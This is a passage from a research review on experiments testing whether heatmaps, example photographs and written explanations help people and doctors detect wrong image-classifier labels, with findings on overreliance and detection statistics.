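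The evidence against Grad-CAM is much weaker. Its wrong-acceptance rate was only 2.2 points higher than with the confidence score alone, and chance could easily produce that difference because each rate is based on roughly 300 decisions. Its d′ was 0.50, marginally better than the baseline. Across all the dog images, including the altered ones, only the extremal-perturbation and similar-photographs groups were significantly less accurate than the confidence-only group.

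The prominent-object map is a useful check on what a heatmap contributes because it contains no information about the classifier. Participants who saw it judged 58.9% of the unaltered dog labels correctly, compared with 58.5% for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. They accepted the fewest wrong labels but also the fewest correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the maps looked poor and made people more inclined to reject labels.

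#### Confident errors

Analysts most need a warning when the classifier is confident and wrong, because the confidence score is then misleading. Nguyen and colleagues sorted photographs by difficulty. Their "hard" set contained photographs the classifier had labeled wrongly with at least 80% confidence and photographs it had labeled correctly with less than 30%. On hard dog photographs, participants were right 45.3% of the time with the confidence score alone and 39.9% with Grad-CAM.

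When the classifier was confidently wrong on images in that set, participants who saw only its confidence score accepted 74% of its labels. The rate was 80% with Grad-CAM, 81% with similar photographs and 85% with extremal perturbation. Each rate is based on only about a hundred decisions, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the three explanations appeared to help. On medium images, where the classifier's confidence was between 40% and 60%, accuracy was 58.1% with Grad-CAM and 52.4% with the confidence score alone.

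#### The effect of the error rate

A classifier in ordinary use makes fewer errors than this one made in the experiment, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for the natural mix of photographs, in which the classifier labels 71% of the dogs correctly with high confidence. Participants who saw similar photographs accepted 97.5% of those easy labels, while those who saw only the classifier's confidence accepted 86.7%.

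This reversed the ranking. In the experiment's even mix, participants who saw similar photographs were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the confidence score (56.7% against 58.3%). In the natural mix they were the most accurate group, at 82.9%. They were also more accurate than a simple rule that accepts every label with at least 50% confidence and rejects the rest (81.1%), while the confidence-only group and all the heatmap groups were less accurate than the rule. Seeing similar photographs led people to accept two thirds of the wrong labels but still gave the best overall accuracy in the natural mix, because correct labels far outnumber wrong ones there.

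#### Familiar objects

Explanations did less harm on everyday objects, which participants could mostly recognise for themselves. Wrong-acceptance rates were close to 40% in four of the five groups. Grad-CAM raised correct acceptance by 3.5 percentage points and wrong acceptance by 1.4, which fits Müller's pattern, in which explanations help only when the classifier is right. Showing participants similar photographs improved both rates.

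Nguyen and colleagues attribute the different results for objects and dogs to how much the competing classes resemble each other. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet. The photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. With dogs, the photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. People who know dogs well might have noticed the difference, but the experiment did not test them.

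The team also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet photographs, including altered ones. The six who saw similar photographs as explanations were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Knowing how heatmaps work did not seem to make Grad-CAM the better aid, but the groups were too small to establish much, and none of the researchers worked without an explanation.

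Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors. The team examined the medium ImageNet photographs misjudged by participants who saw similar photographs, and considered the official label debatable for about 63% of them.

### Judging a prediction from its explanation

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked how convincing an explanation is by itself. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so that participants could not answer from their own knowledge.

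The researchers tested four methods. Grad-CAM explains an existing network, while the other three are classifiers with explanations built into how they work. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and shows that evidence in a heatmap. ProtoPNet compares regions of the image with patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

| | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
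|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. For Grad-CAM on birds, the rates at which they believed correct and wrong predictions give a d′ of only about 0.15, so participants shown the heatmaps could barely tell the two apart.

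Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because every participant saw an explanation and nobody knows how many predictions they would have believed without one. The researchers left out a group without explanations because, with the class names also hidden, those participants would have had nothing to judge. The 67% figure therefore does not measure an increase caused by Grad-CAM, and it is not comparable to the rates at which people accept wrong labels they can read.

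The second task is more informative about errors. Participants saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own heatmap and no class name, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier's own choice was correct and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. They also had to say which of the four the classifier had chosen, and when the classifier was wrong, they identified its choice 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps thus revealed something about the classifier's choice, which an engineer could use, but almost nothing about which bird was in the photograph, which is what an analyst needs to know.

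Participants liked the explanations even though the explanations barely helped them find errors. They were asked how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted an extra 6.2% accuracy for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for science or education, and 10.9% for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving. People who choose software this way would give up accuracy to get explanations.

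*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of *HIVE*, arguing that people differ too much when they put numbers on vague impressions, and that the study showed the training patches differently from how the classifiers use them. The second objection affects the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but not for Grad-CAM.

### More agreement without more accuracy

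Müller describes several other experiments in which heatmaps increased people's agreement with a classifier but did not improve their accuracy. In a 2018 study by Stock and Cisse, participants with heatmaps agreed with the classifier even when it was wrong.

Cau and colleagues (2023) found that participants who saw heatmaps agreed more often with the classifier's uncertain predictions, and less often with its confident ones, than participants who saw no explanation. If the classifier's confidence is a guide to its accuracy, this is the opposite of what a developer would want. One comparison favoured heatmaps. When the classifier was confident but wrong, participants were more accurate with heatmaps than with example images.

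Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the heatmaps. Well-placed, easily understood heatmaps led participants to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong. In a second study from the same year, people working with heatmaps outperformed the classifier alone, even when the heatmaps were distorted. The improvement therefore probably came from the people rather than from information in the heatmaps.

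Other researchers have also found little relationship between a heatmap's quality and participants' accuracy. When Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces, accuracy was about the same with normal and distorted heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues compared participants' accuracy with three common scores for how well a heatmap locates the object. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and the correlations for dogs and for extremal perturbation were close to zero. Kim and colleagues found similarly weak relationships.

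*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about such results. People often succeeded despite badly placed heatmaps, which suggests they could solve the task just by looking at the photograph. Heatmaps from different methods also differ in appearance and complexity, so a difference in performance may not come from how correct the heatmaps are.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

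Results are somewhat better when people have to understand the classifier instead of the photograph. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether the 2014 network VGG16 would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants first studied 12 similar examples, six where the network had succeeded and six where it had failed. Half of the participants saw heatmaps on the examples, but nobody saw one on the new photograph.

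The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score back through the network to the pixels. Participants who saw them predicted the network's behaviour correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). The benefit is small, and the evidence for it is thin. Half of the participants saw the network's scores for the ten most likely classes, but this made no significant difference. Neither the heatmaps nor the scores affected how confident participants felt.

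Participants remained poor at anticipating errors. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's successes, but only 46.9% of the cases where it detected an animal that was not there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about types of error because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly found no animal.

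The heatmaps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, those with heatmaps mostly named parts of the animal or things attached to it, such as legs, fur or a saddle. These made up 84% of the features they listed, compared with 55% for participants without heatmaps, who more often mentioned the background, colour or lighting. A heatmap cannot easily show that a photograph is too dark, so it may draw attention away from a cause of error that affects the whole image.

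In 2025, Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods on ResNet-50 with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier got that class right, and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backprop and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM's error was significantly lower than that of the other two methods, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants wrongly predicted the classifier's result on 37% of the individual photographs with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME, a significant difference. Grad-CAM was not significantly better than Guided Backprop on this task.

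Participants reported about the same trust and satisfaction with all three methods. They had no reason to distrust Guided Backprop, although its maps look almost the same for a trained network and one with random weights. Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their experiment ranks the three methods but does not show that any of them is better than no heatmap. They also did not ask participants to accept or reject a label.

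### Explanations that contradict the label

A heatmap for a wrong label often highlights the same object as a heatmap for the right one, so it gives the reader little evidence that the label is wrong. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied explanations that could visibly conflict with the label. They recruited 136 people, mostly with some knowledge of birds, and used a short quiz to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant identified 12 birds without help, then saw the classifier's label and an explanation, and answered again.

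About half of the participants saw three similar photographs from the training set. The others read a sentence that a language model from 2016 had generated from the image, describing features such as a white belly and a grey head. For each participant, six labels were wrong, and half of the explanations did not fit the label. For example, the classifier labelled a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three similar photographs showed Tennessee warblers.

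Whether the photographs fit the label mattered most for experts who had identified the bird correctly and then saw a wrong label. They kept their own answer 57% of the time when the photographs did not fit the label, but only 29% of the time when they saw three photographs that did. The written explanations had no comparable effect.

Photographs that fitted the label also made correct advice more persuasive. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to a correct label 26 percentage points more often when the photographs fitted than when they did not. For written explanations, the difference was three points. Examples that fit a label therefore seem to make it more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, and examples help people catch errors only if they tend not to fit when the label is wrong.

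This may explain part of the dog-breed result, because Nguyen and colleagues drew their similar photographs only from the class the classifier had predicted, so the photographs always fitted the label. Software that searched all classes could find photographs that visibly conflict with the label, and the bird experiment suggests that knowledgeable users would respond to the conflict. That experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts would accompany real errors, because Spitzer and colleagues chose equal numbers of fitting and non-fitting explanations.

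Their results for overall accuracy are less clear. Non-experts shown similar photographs were right 49.3% of the time when the explanations fitted and 36.7% when they did not, but the main statistical analysis found no significant effect of fit on accuracy across all participants. No group saw only the label. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues describe the written half of the study in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. In that half, they also varied the tone of the explanations, using "definitely" in some and "might be" in others when naming a bird's species.

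In a later experiment, Spitzer and colleagues used architectural styles instead of birds, again with written explanations. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, incorrect explanations reduced both people's accuracy while working with the AI and their ability to do the task alone afterwards. In the learning studies that Müller reviewed, by contrast, heatmaps improved people's later performance without help. People can apparently learn both right and wrong features from explanations.

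## Why a heatmap can make a wrong classification convincing

The dog-breed experiment by Nguyen and colleagues and the *HIVE* studies both found people believing wrong outputs that came with a heatmap. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations. Several may be true at once, but they predict different results, and researchers have tested some of them only with text or mazes.

### Inferring the right answer from the right place

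People may assume that if a classifier relies on the right part of an image, its answer is right. This assumption works fairly well for colleagues, because someone who calls a vehicle a tank and points to the turret has usually recognised a turret. But a classifier can rely on the same part of the image and mistake a crate on a flatbed truck for a turret.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in programs that answer questions about images. Heatmaps over relevant regions often misled users when the program's answer was wrong. When the team added a second map showing where the program tends to make mistakes, users became about 30% better at judging whether an answer was correct.

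In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied which parts of an image were highlighted. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right 95% of the time for half of the groups and 70% for the others. The researchers drew red boxes by hand, over telling features such as ears and snouts for some students and over background or nondescript fur for others. The remaining students saw no boxes. Afterwards, the students predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

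Students who had seen the meaningless boxes predicted significantly fewer successes than either of the other groups, whether the classifier had been right 95% or 70% of the time. Meaningful boxes did not make the classifier seem more accurate than no boxes did. The experiment therefore supports only half of the proposed cause, that a strange location lowers people's opinion of the classifier. Each group had only about ten students, and they could see for themselves whether an animal was a cat. A sensible location may count for more when people cannot identify the object. The experiment also measured opinions of the classifier as a whole, not whether people accepted wrong labels.

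Related evidence comes from a text task in which Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*) gave 136 people answers to questions about short passages. Half the answers were wrong. Participants found highlights made by people more helpful than highlights made by software. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to perform worse. Participants rated highlights from integrated gradients lowest for helpfulness and trust, yet the group that saw them scored highest, although the differences between groups were not significant. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare the highlights with their own idea of what is relevant, and trust the answer if the two match. Since half the answers were wrong, any source of distrust would have improved performance.

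If people accept a classification because the heatmap is in the right place, they should accept fewer when it is badly placed. The evidence for this is poor. In most of the relevant experiments that Müller reviewed, map quality had little effect on performance. People may also ignore the map. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether they would recommend classifiers with faults other than bias, such as wrongly labelled training images. The participants tended to disregard the maps and judge by the classifier's labels.

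### Similar maps for right and wrong labels

Readers can use a heatmap to spot a wrong label only if the map looks different when the label is wrong. Maps for two competing labels can be almost identical, as in the tank and truck example. Müller thinks this is why, in three of the reviewed publications, including *HIVE*, heatmaps failed to help people deal with errors. In the experiments with leaves and foxes, heatmaps became less useful as the features that separated the two classes became more alike.

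*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) averaged integrated-gradients maps over 500 test images, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. It did not involve human participants. The two averages clearly differed for artificial images but showed no obvious difference for X-rays. Averages can hide differences between individual maps, so a particular map might still help an analyst spot an error.

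*Towards Generalization in Subitizing with Neuro-Symbolic Loss using Holographic Reduced Representations* (2023) provides a counterexample from networks that count small numbers of objects. When a conventionally trained network counted correctly, its heatmaps highlighted the objects and their surroundings. When it miscounted, they often showed a bright bridge between separate objects. A heatmap can reveal this kind of miscount because the error is partly about where one object ends and another begins, but it may show no similar sign when a network mistakes a truck for a tank.

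One result reported by Müller only partly fits this account. Shen and Huang (2020) found that heatmaps made people worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes when the competing classes looked alike, which fits. But heatmaps also did harm when the classifier had learned to associate a class with a background, even though the map should have looked suspicious in those cases.

The similarity between maps for correct and wrong labels explains why people get no warning of an error, but not why they would accept more wrong labels than they would without a map. A map that carries no information should leave acceptance unchanged unless people infer something from it, such as that the classifier must be right because it relied on the right part of the image.

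### Whether the reader can verify the label

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. In its main example, a program reports that a maze has a route to the exit. A person can confirm this only by solving the maze, unless the program also draws the route, in which case they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

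Most explanations describe what influenced the program. According to Fok and Weld, such explanations fail in two ways. If the program has a plausible reason for a wrong answer, the explanation reassures the reader. If it has a bad reason for a right answer, the reader either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. The exceptions are cases where the explanation exposes an obvious fault, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung.

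They also discuss a harder maze problem, in which the program must say which of three exits has the shortest route. Drawing the route to the chosen exit doesn't show that the answer is right, because another route might be shorter. They predict that people would need to see all three routes, though they did not test this. Similarly, a heatmap for "tank" doesn't show whether the evidence for "truck" is stronger. Adding a heatmap for "truck" wouldn't show this either, because two heatmaps, unlike two routes, can't be measured against each other.

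For each of 29 tasks from published experiments, Fok and Weld checked whether people working with the AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone.

| | Tasks | People with AI beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation does not allow verification | 21 | No |
| Explanation does not allow verification | 3 | Yes, but also without the explanation |
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | Yes |

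Four of the five successes involved answering questions, mostly with written reasons, and the fifth was a maze task. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and the *HIVE* studies are among the 21 failures.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public. Requiring the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could considerably reduce how often people accept wrong AI answers without meeting it.

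Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on what the reader knows. A sharp heatmap might point an analyst to a gun barrel they had overlooked, and the barrel would help confirm the label. The argument would be seriously weakened if heatmaps regularly helped people reject wrong labels even when the highlighted area gave them no way to check.

### The effort of checking

Even when people can verify an answer, they may decide checking isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should then reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. The team tested this in five maze studies with 731 participants.

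Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Some groups also saw the AI's suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Participants first practised with feedback, then solved further mazes without it.

In the first study, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 cells. In mazes of 50 by 50 cells, it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. The smaller mazes were easy to solve unaided, so the highlighted route saved little work.

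The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contain the same information but are tedious to follow. In both medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlights. People given written directions accepted about as many as those who saw no explanation, so merely showing an explanation did not make the AI more persuasive in this task.

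A third, exploratory study made errors easier to see in the large mazes. For 16 people, the highlighting stopped where the route hit a wall. For 15 others, it turned blue from that point on, and none of these 15 accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so their true rate of accepting them may not be zero, but they clearly overrelied less than people with ordinary highlights.

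In the fourth study, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance. The fifth study measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to read.

These studies are good evidence that overreliance changes with effort and reward, but weaker evidence about heatmaps. A route through a wall is visibly wrong, and the blue highlighting marked the error outright. Software can mark errors in a maze because it has the positions of the walls. A classifier that could detect its own mistakes in a photograph could usually avoid making them. With an ordinary heatmap, the analyst still has to identify the vehicle, and reading the heatmap takes additional effort. In some of the experiments that Müller reviewed, people worked more slowly with heatmaps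 than without explanations.

The size of a maze is also only one kind of difficulty. Anyone patient enough can solve a large maze, but patience won't make a blurred vehicle sharp. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) studied this second kind, called decision difficulty, in a text task. The 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. All saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

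The team measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

A biography scores 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if people's choices are spread evenly over the five professions. If 80% choose the same profession, the score is 0.25. The score does not depend on whether the most popular answer is correct.

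On easy biographies, participants with highlights agreed with wrong predictions less often than those without. The benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies participants with highlights agreed slightly more often. The overall change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the evidence is not strong. Only 14 biographies had wrong predictions. When Zhang and colleagues grouped these by difficulty and compared participants' answers with people's unaided answers, they found no significant difference in how much the AI's errors had swayed participants with and without highlights.

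The two sets of results are compatible. Highlights helped in large mazes because a person could recognise an error once the route led to it. They helped with easy biographies because readers already had a good idea of the answer. An analyst judging a doubtful vehicle in a satellite image has neither advantage, so a heatmap is likely to be least useful for the labels that the analyst most needs help with.

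### Attention drawn away from the rest of the image

A bright patch may also keep people from examining the rest of the image. In the vehicle park, an analyst who studies the red area over the front of the hull could miss a rear wheel that would identify the vehicle as a truck.

Müller draws on older research on cueing, in which a system marks possible targets for a person searching an image. Correct marks consistently helped people find targets. When the marks were wrong, people missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent.

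There is less evidence from heatmaps themselves. Puri and colleagues (2019) showed experienced chess players heatmaps of the squares that mattered for the next move. One type of heatmap improved the players' choices, but two others made them worse because they highlighted too few squares or too many. Players could apparently overlook squares the map left out. Müller had to exclude studies of heatmaps in target detection because they did not separate the effect of the map from that of the AI's answer.

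The same problem affects the vehicle park, because the box around the vehicle already directs attention and the label may anchor the analyst's judgement. Later experiments with radar image readers examine this anchoring effect. To isolate the heatmap's effect, an experiment would have to add a heatmap to the box and label, place the decisive evidence outside the highlighted area, and record where people looked. If they examined the rest of the vehicle as thoroughly as they did with only the box and label, this explanation would be wrong.

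### The case for heatmaps as a reminder of error

Two studies by Yang, Folke and colleagues suggest that heatmaps can have the opposite effect and make people more suspicious. Their premise is that people expect a classifier to see what they themselves see, which the researchers call belief projection. A strange heatmap can correct that expectation.

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 had given a photograph. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. Some participants saw explanations chosen by Bayesian Teaching, a method that simulates a learner and selects the examples most likely to lead that learner to the classifier's answer. The method produces a heatmap when it is applied to pixels instead of whole photographs.

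| Correct predictions of the classifier's label | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Statistical comparisons across all the groups separated the effect of the heatmaps from that of the examples. Heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's errors but made them worse at predicting its successes. They helped most with errors on familiar objects, which people had been surest the classifier would get right. In one photograph of a barn, for instance, the heatmap highlighted the weathervane more than the building, which hinted that the classifier had labeled the photograph "flagpole".

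The figures in the table look like a change of threshold. If predicting that the classifier was right counts as acceptance, people without explanations had a d′ of 0.60 and a c of −0.75, and people with examples and heatmaps had a d′ of 0.65 and a c of −0.48. Those with explanations were more sceptical, but hardly better at telling errors from successes. Their scepticism led to more correct predictions because the classifier was usually wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would have produced 80.0% correct predictions without explanations and 75.4% with them.

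Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the idea into a formula. They propose that people compare the heatmap with the one they would draw themselves to justify each label, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]

Here x is the image, e is the heatmap and c is a label the classifier might have chosen. P(c | x) is the person's belief before seeing the heatmap, and the sum covers all possible labels. s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the heatmap and the person's own drawing for that label, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the two diverge.

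Suppose λ is 4 and a person thinks there is a 20% chance that the classifier labelled a barn "flagpole". If the heatmap has a similarity of 0.8 to their drawing for "flagpole" and 0.3 to their drawing for "barn", their belief in "flagpole" rises to 65%. If the labels are instead "tank" and "truck", each with a 50% chance, the person would colour in the same vehicle for both, so the similarities might be 0.80 and 0.75. Belief in "tank" would then rise only to 55%. The theory therefore also implies that heatmaps give little information when two labels refer to the same part of the image.

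To test the theory, the team collected drawings from 137 people and predictions about ResNet-50 from 87 others, using 89 photographs. Without heatmaps, people expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time. Heatmaps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and slightly worsened them when it was right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, the heatmap made predictions less accurate. The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Part of that correlation comes from using the answers of people without heatmaps as the starting beliefs, but the full theory predicted significantly better than those beliefs alone.

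Both experiments used AI-focused tasks, in which participants had to work out what the classifier had called the object in a photograph. They usually knew what the object was, such as a barn, but did not see the classifier's label, so they had nothing to accept or reject. An analyst sees the label and has to work out what the object is. The benefit was also greatest for familiar objects, and an analyst would probably reject a wrong label for those without help.

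### What each account predicts

Adding a heatmap to a label should have a different effect under each account.

| Account | Expected effect of adding a heatmap |
|---|---|
| The right place implies the right answer | People accept more labels, right or wrong, when the map covers the object, and fewer when it covers the background |
| Maps for right and wrong labels look alike | d′ does not improve, except for errors in which the classifier relied on an unusual place |
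| The map does not allow verification | d′ improves only if the map reveals a feature that the reader can check and that helps to settle the label |
| Checking costs effort | Wrong acceptance falls only if the map makes checking quicker; higher stakes also lower it, with or without a map |
| The map narrows attention | People miss more evidence outside the highlighted area |
| The map is a reminder that the classifier can err | People accept fewer labels, right or wrong, especially for familiar objects |

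## Experiments with doctors reading medical images

Researchers have tested explanations on doctors more often than on any other trained image readers. Doctors also resemble imagery analysts more than laypeople judging dog breeds do, because they search unclear images for small signs and are accountable for what they report.

### What a heatmap adds to the model's output

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested heatmaps on photographs of the retina. Ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels, on a five-step scale starting at "none". They read 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients under three conditions: without help, with a bar chart of the model's predictions across the grades, and with the bar chart plus an integrated-gradients heatmap.

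The first two columns below give the doctors' average results for moderate or worse disease. The other two give d′ and c, which are approximate because they are calculated from those averages. The d′ value measures how well the doctors told the two groups of eyes apart, and a lower c means they were more willing to report disease.

| | Diseased eyes detected | Other eyes correctly cleared | d′ | c |
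|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% | 2.65 | 0.50 |
| Predictions | 87.5% | 96.1% | 2.91 | 0.31 |
| Predictions and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% | 2.91 | 0.24 |

The predictions made the doctors better at finding disease. Adding the heatmap did not increase d′ but lowered the threshold slightly further. The confidence intervals for that last difference overlap, so it would mean little by itself, but the results for exact grades are consistent with it. Predictions with heatmaps improved accuracy for patients who had retinopathy (P < 0.001) and reduced it for patients who did not (P = 0.006), for whom every mistake is an overdiagnosis because "none" is the lowest grade.

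One possible reason is that integrated gradients divide a score among the pixels of an image whether or not the image contains disease, so coloured spots can also appear on a healthy retina. A doctor looking for tiny haemorrhages may mistake one of those spots for a lesion.

For most cases, predictions with heatmaps were only as effective as predictions alone. Both kinds of help increased grading time, but this time fell as the experiment went on, most sharply with heatmaps, so practice may remove some of the added time. The published averages do not separate out the photographs that the model graded wrongly, so they show a tendency to overdiagnose but not how often doctors accepted a wrong grade from the model.

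Later tests have also found little extra benefit from saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of chest X-rays in which maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance.

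*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) found a clearer benefit, but it tested only correct advice. Physicians diagnosed eight cases with advice that experts had verified, and marks on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible helped those who were not specialists in the task. This fits Müller's finding that heatmaps help in image-focused tasks when the classifier is right. The experiment could not measure overreliance, because a physician who accepted all the advice without looking at the X-rays would have diagnosed every case correctly.

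### Explanations of wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps protect doctors from a model with a known fault. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases had no AI prediction, to establish a baseline, and six had one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

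Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the team had deliberately biased. One of these favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. In principle, doctors could detect this bias from the model's heatmaps. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

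| Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73% baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With biased models, the heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but the heatmaps did not solve the problem.

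This failure is surprising because, in engineers' work, heatmaps are best at exposing biased classifiers. But an engineer can see the heatmap highlight the bones in one patient after another, whereas a clinician sees one patient and has to recognise that the bones are irrelevant to this diagnosis.

Kayser and colleagues examined ordinary errors and added written explanations to the comparison. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students trained in chest X-rays, most of them not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

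The researchers randomized the order of the conditions for each participant. They told participants that each condition used a different AI model, although the same classifier produced all the advice. They selected the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time, and the wrong advice came from its real mistakes. The written explanations came from a language component trained on sentences from radiology reports, so they had the tone of a colleague's report.

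Averaged over all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants who read only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants also ranked the model with written explanations highest and judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average, although the two were equally accurate.

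Written explanations therefore caused more overreliance than heatmaps did. It is less certain that they caused more than no explanation did, because that difference was significant only when the wrong advice came with a comparatively accurate explanation.

Three radiologists had rated the factual accuracy of every explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation of wrong advice can still score well. For example, a written explanation may correctly describe a cloudy area at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, and a heatmap may highlight the same area. When wrong advice came with a written explanation that was rated highly for accuracy, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

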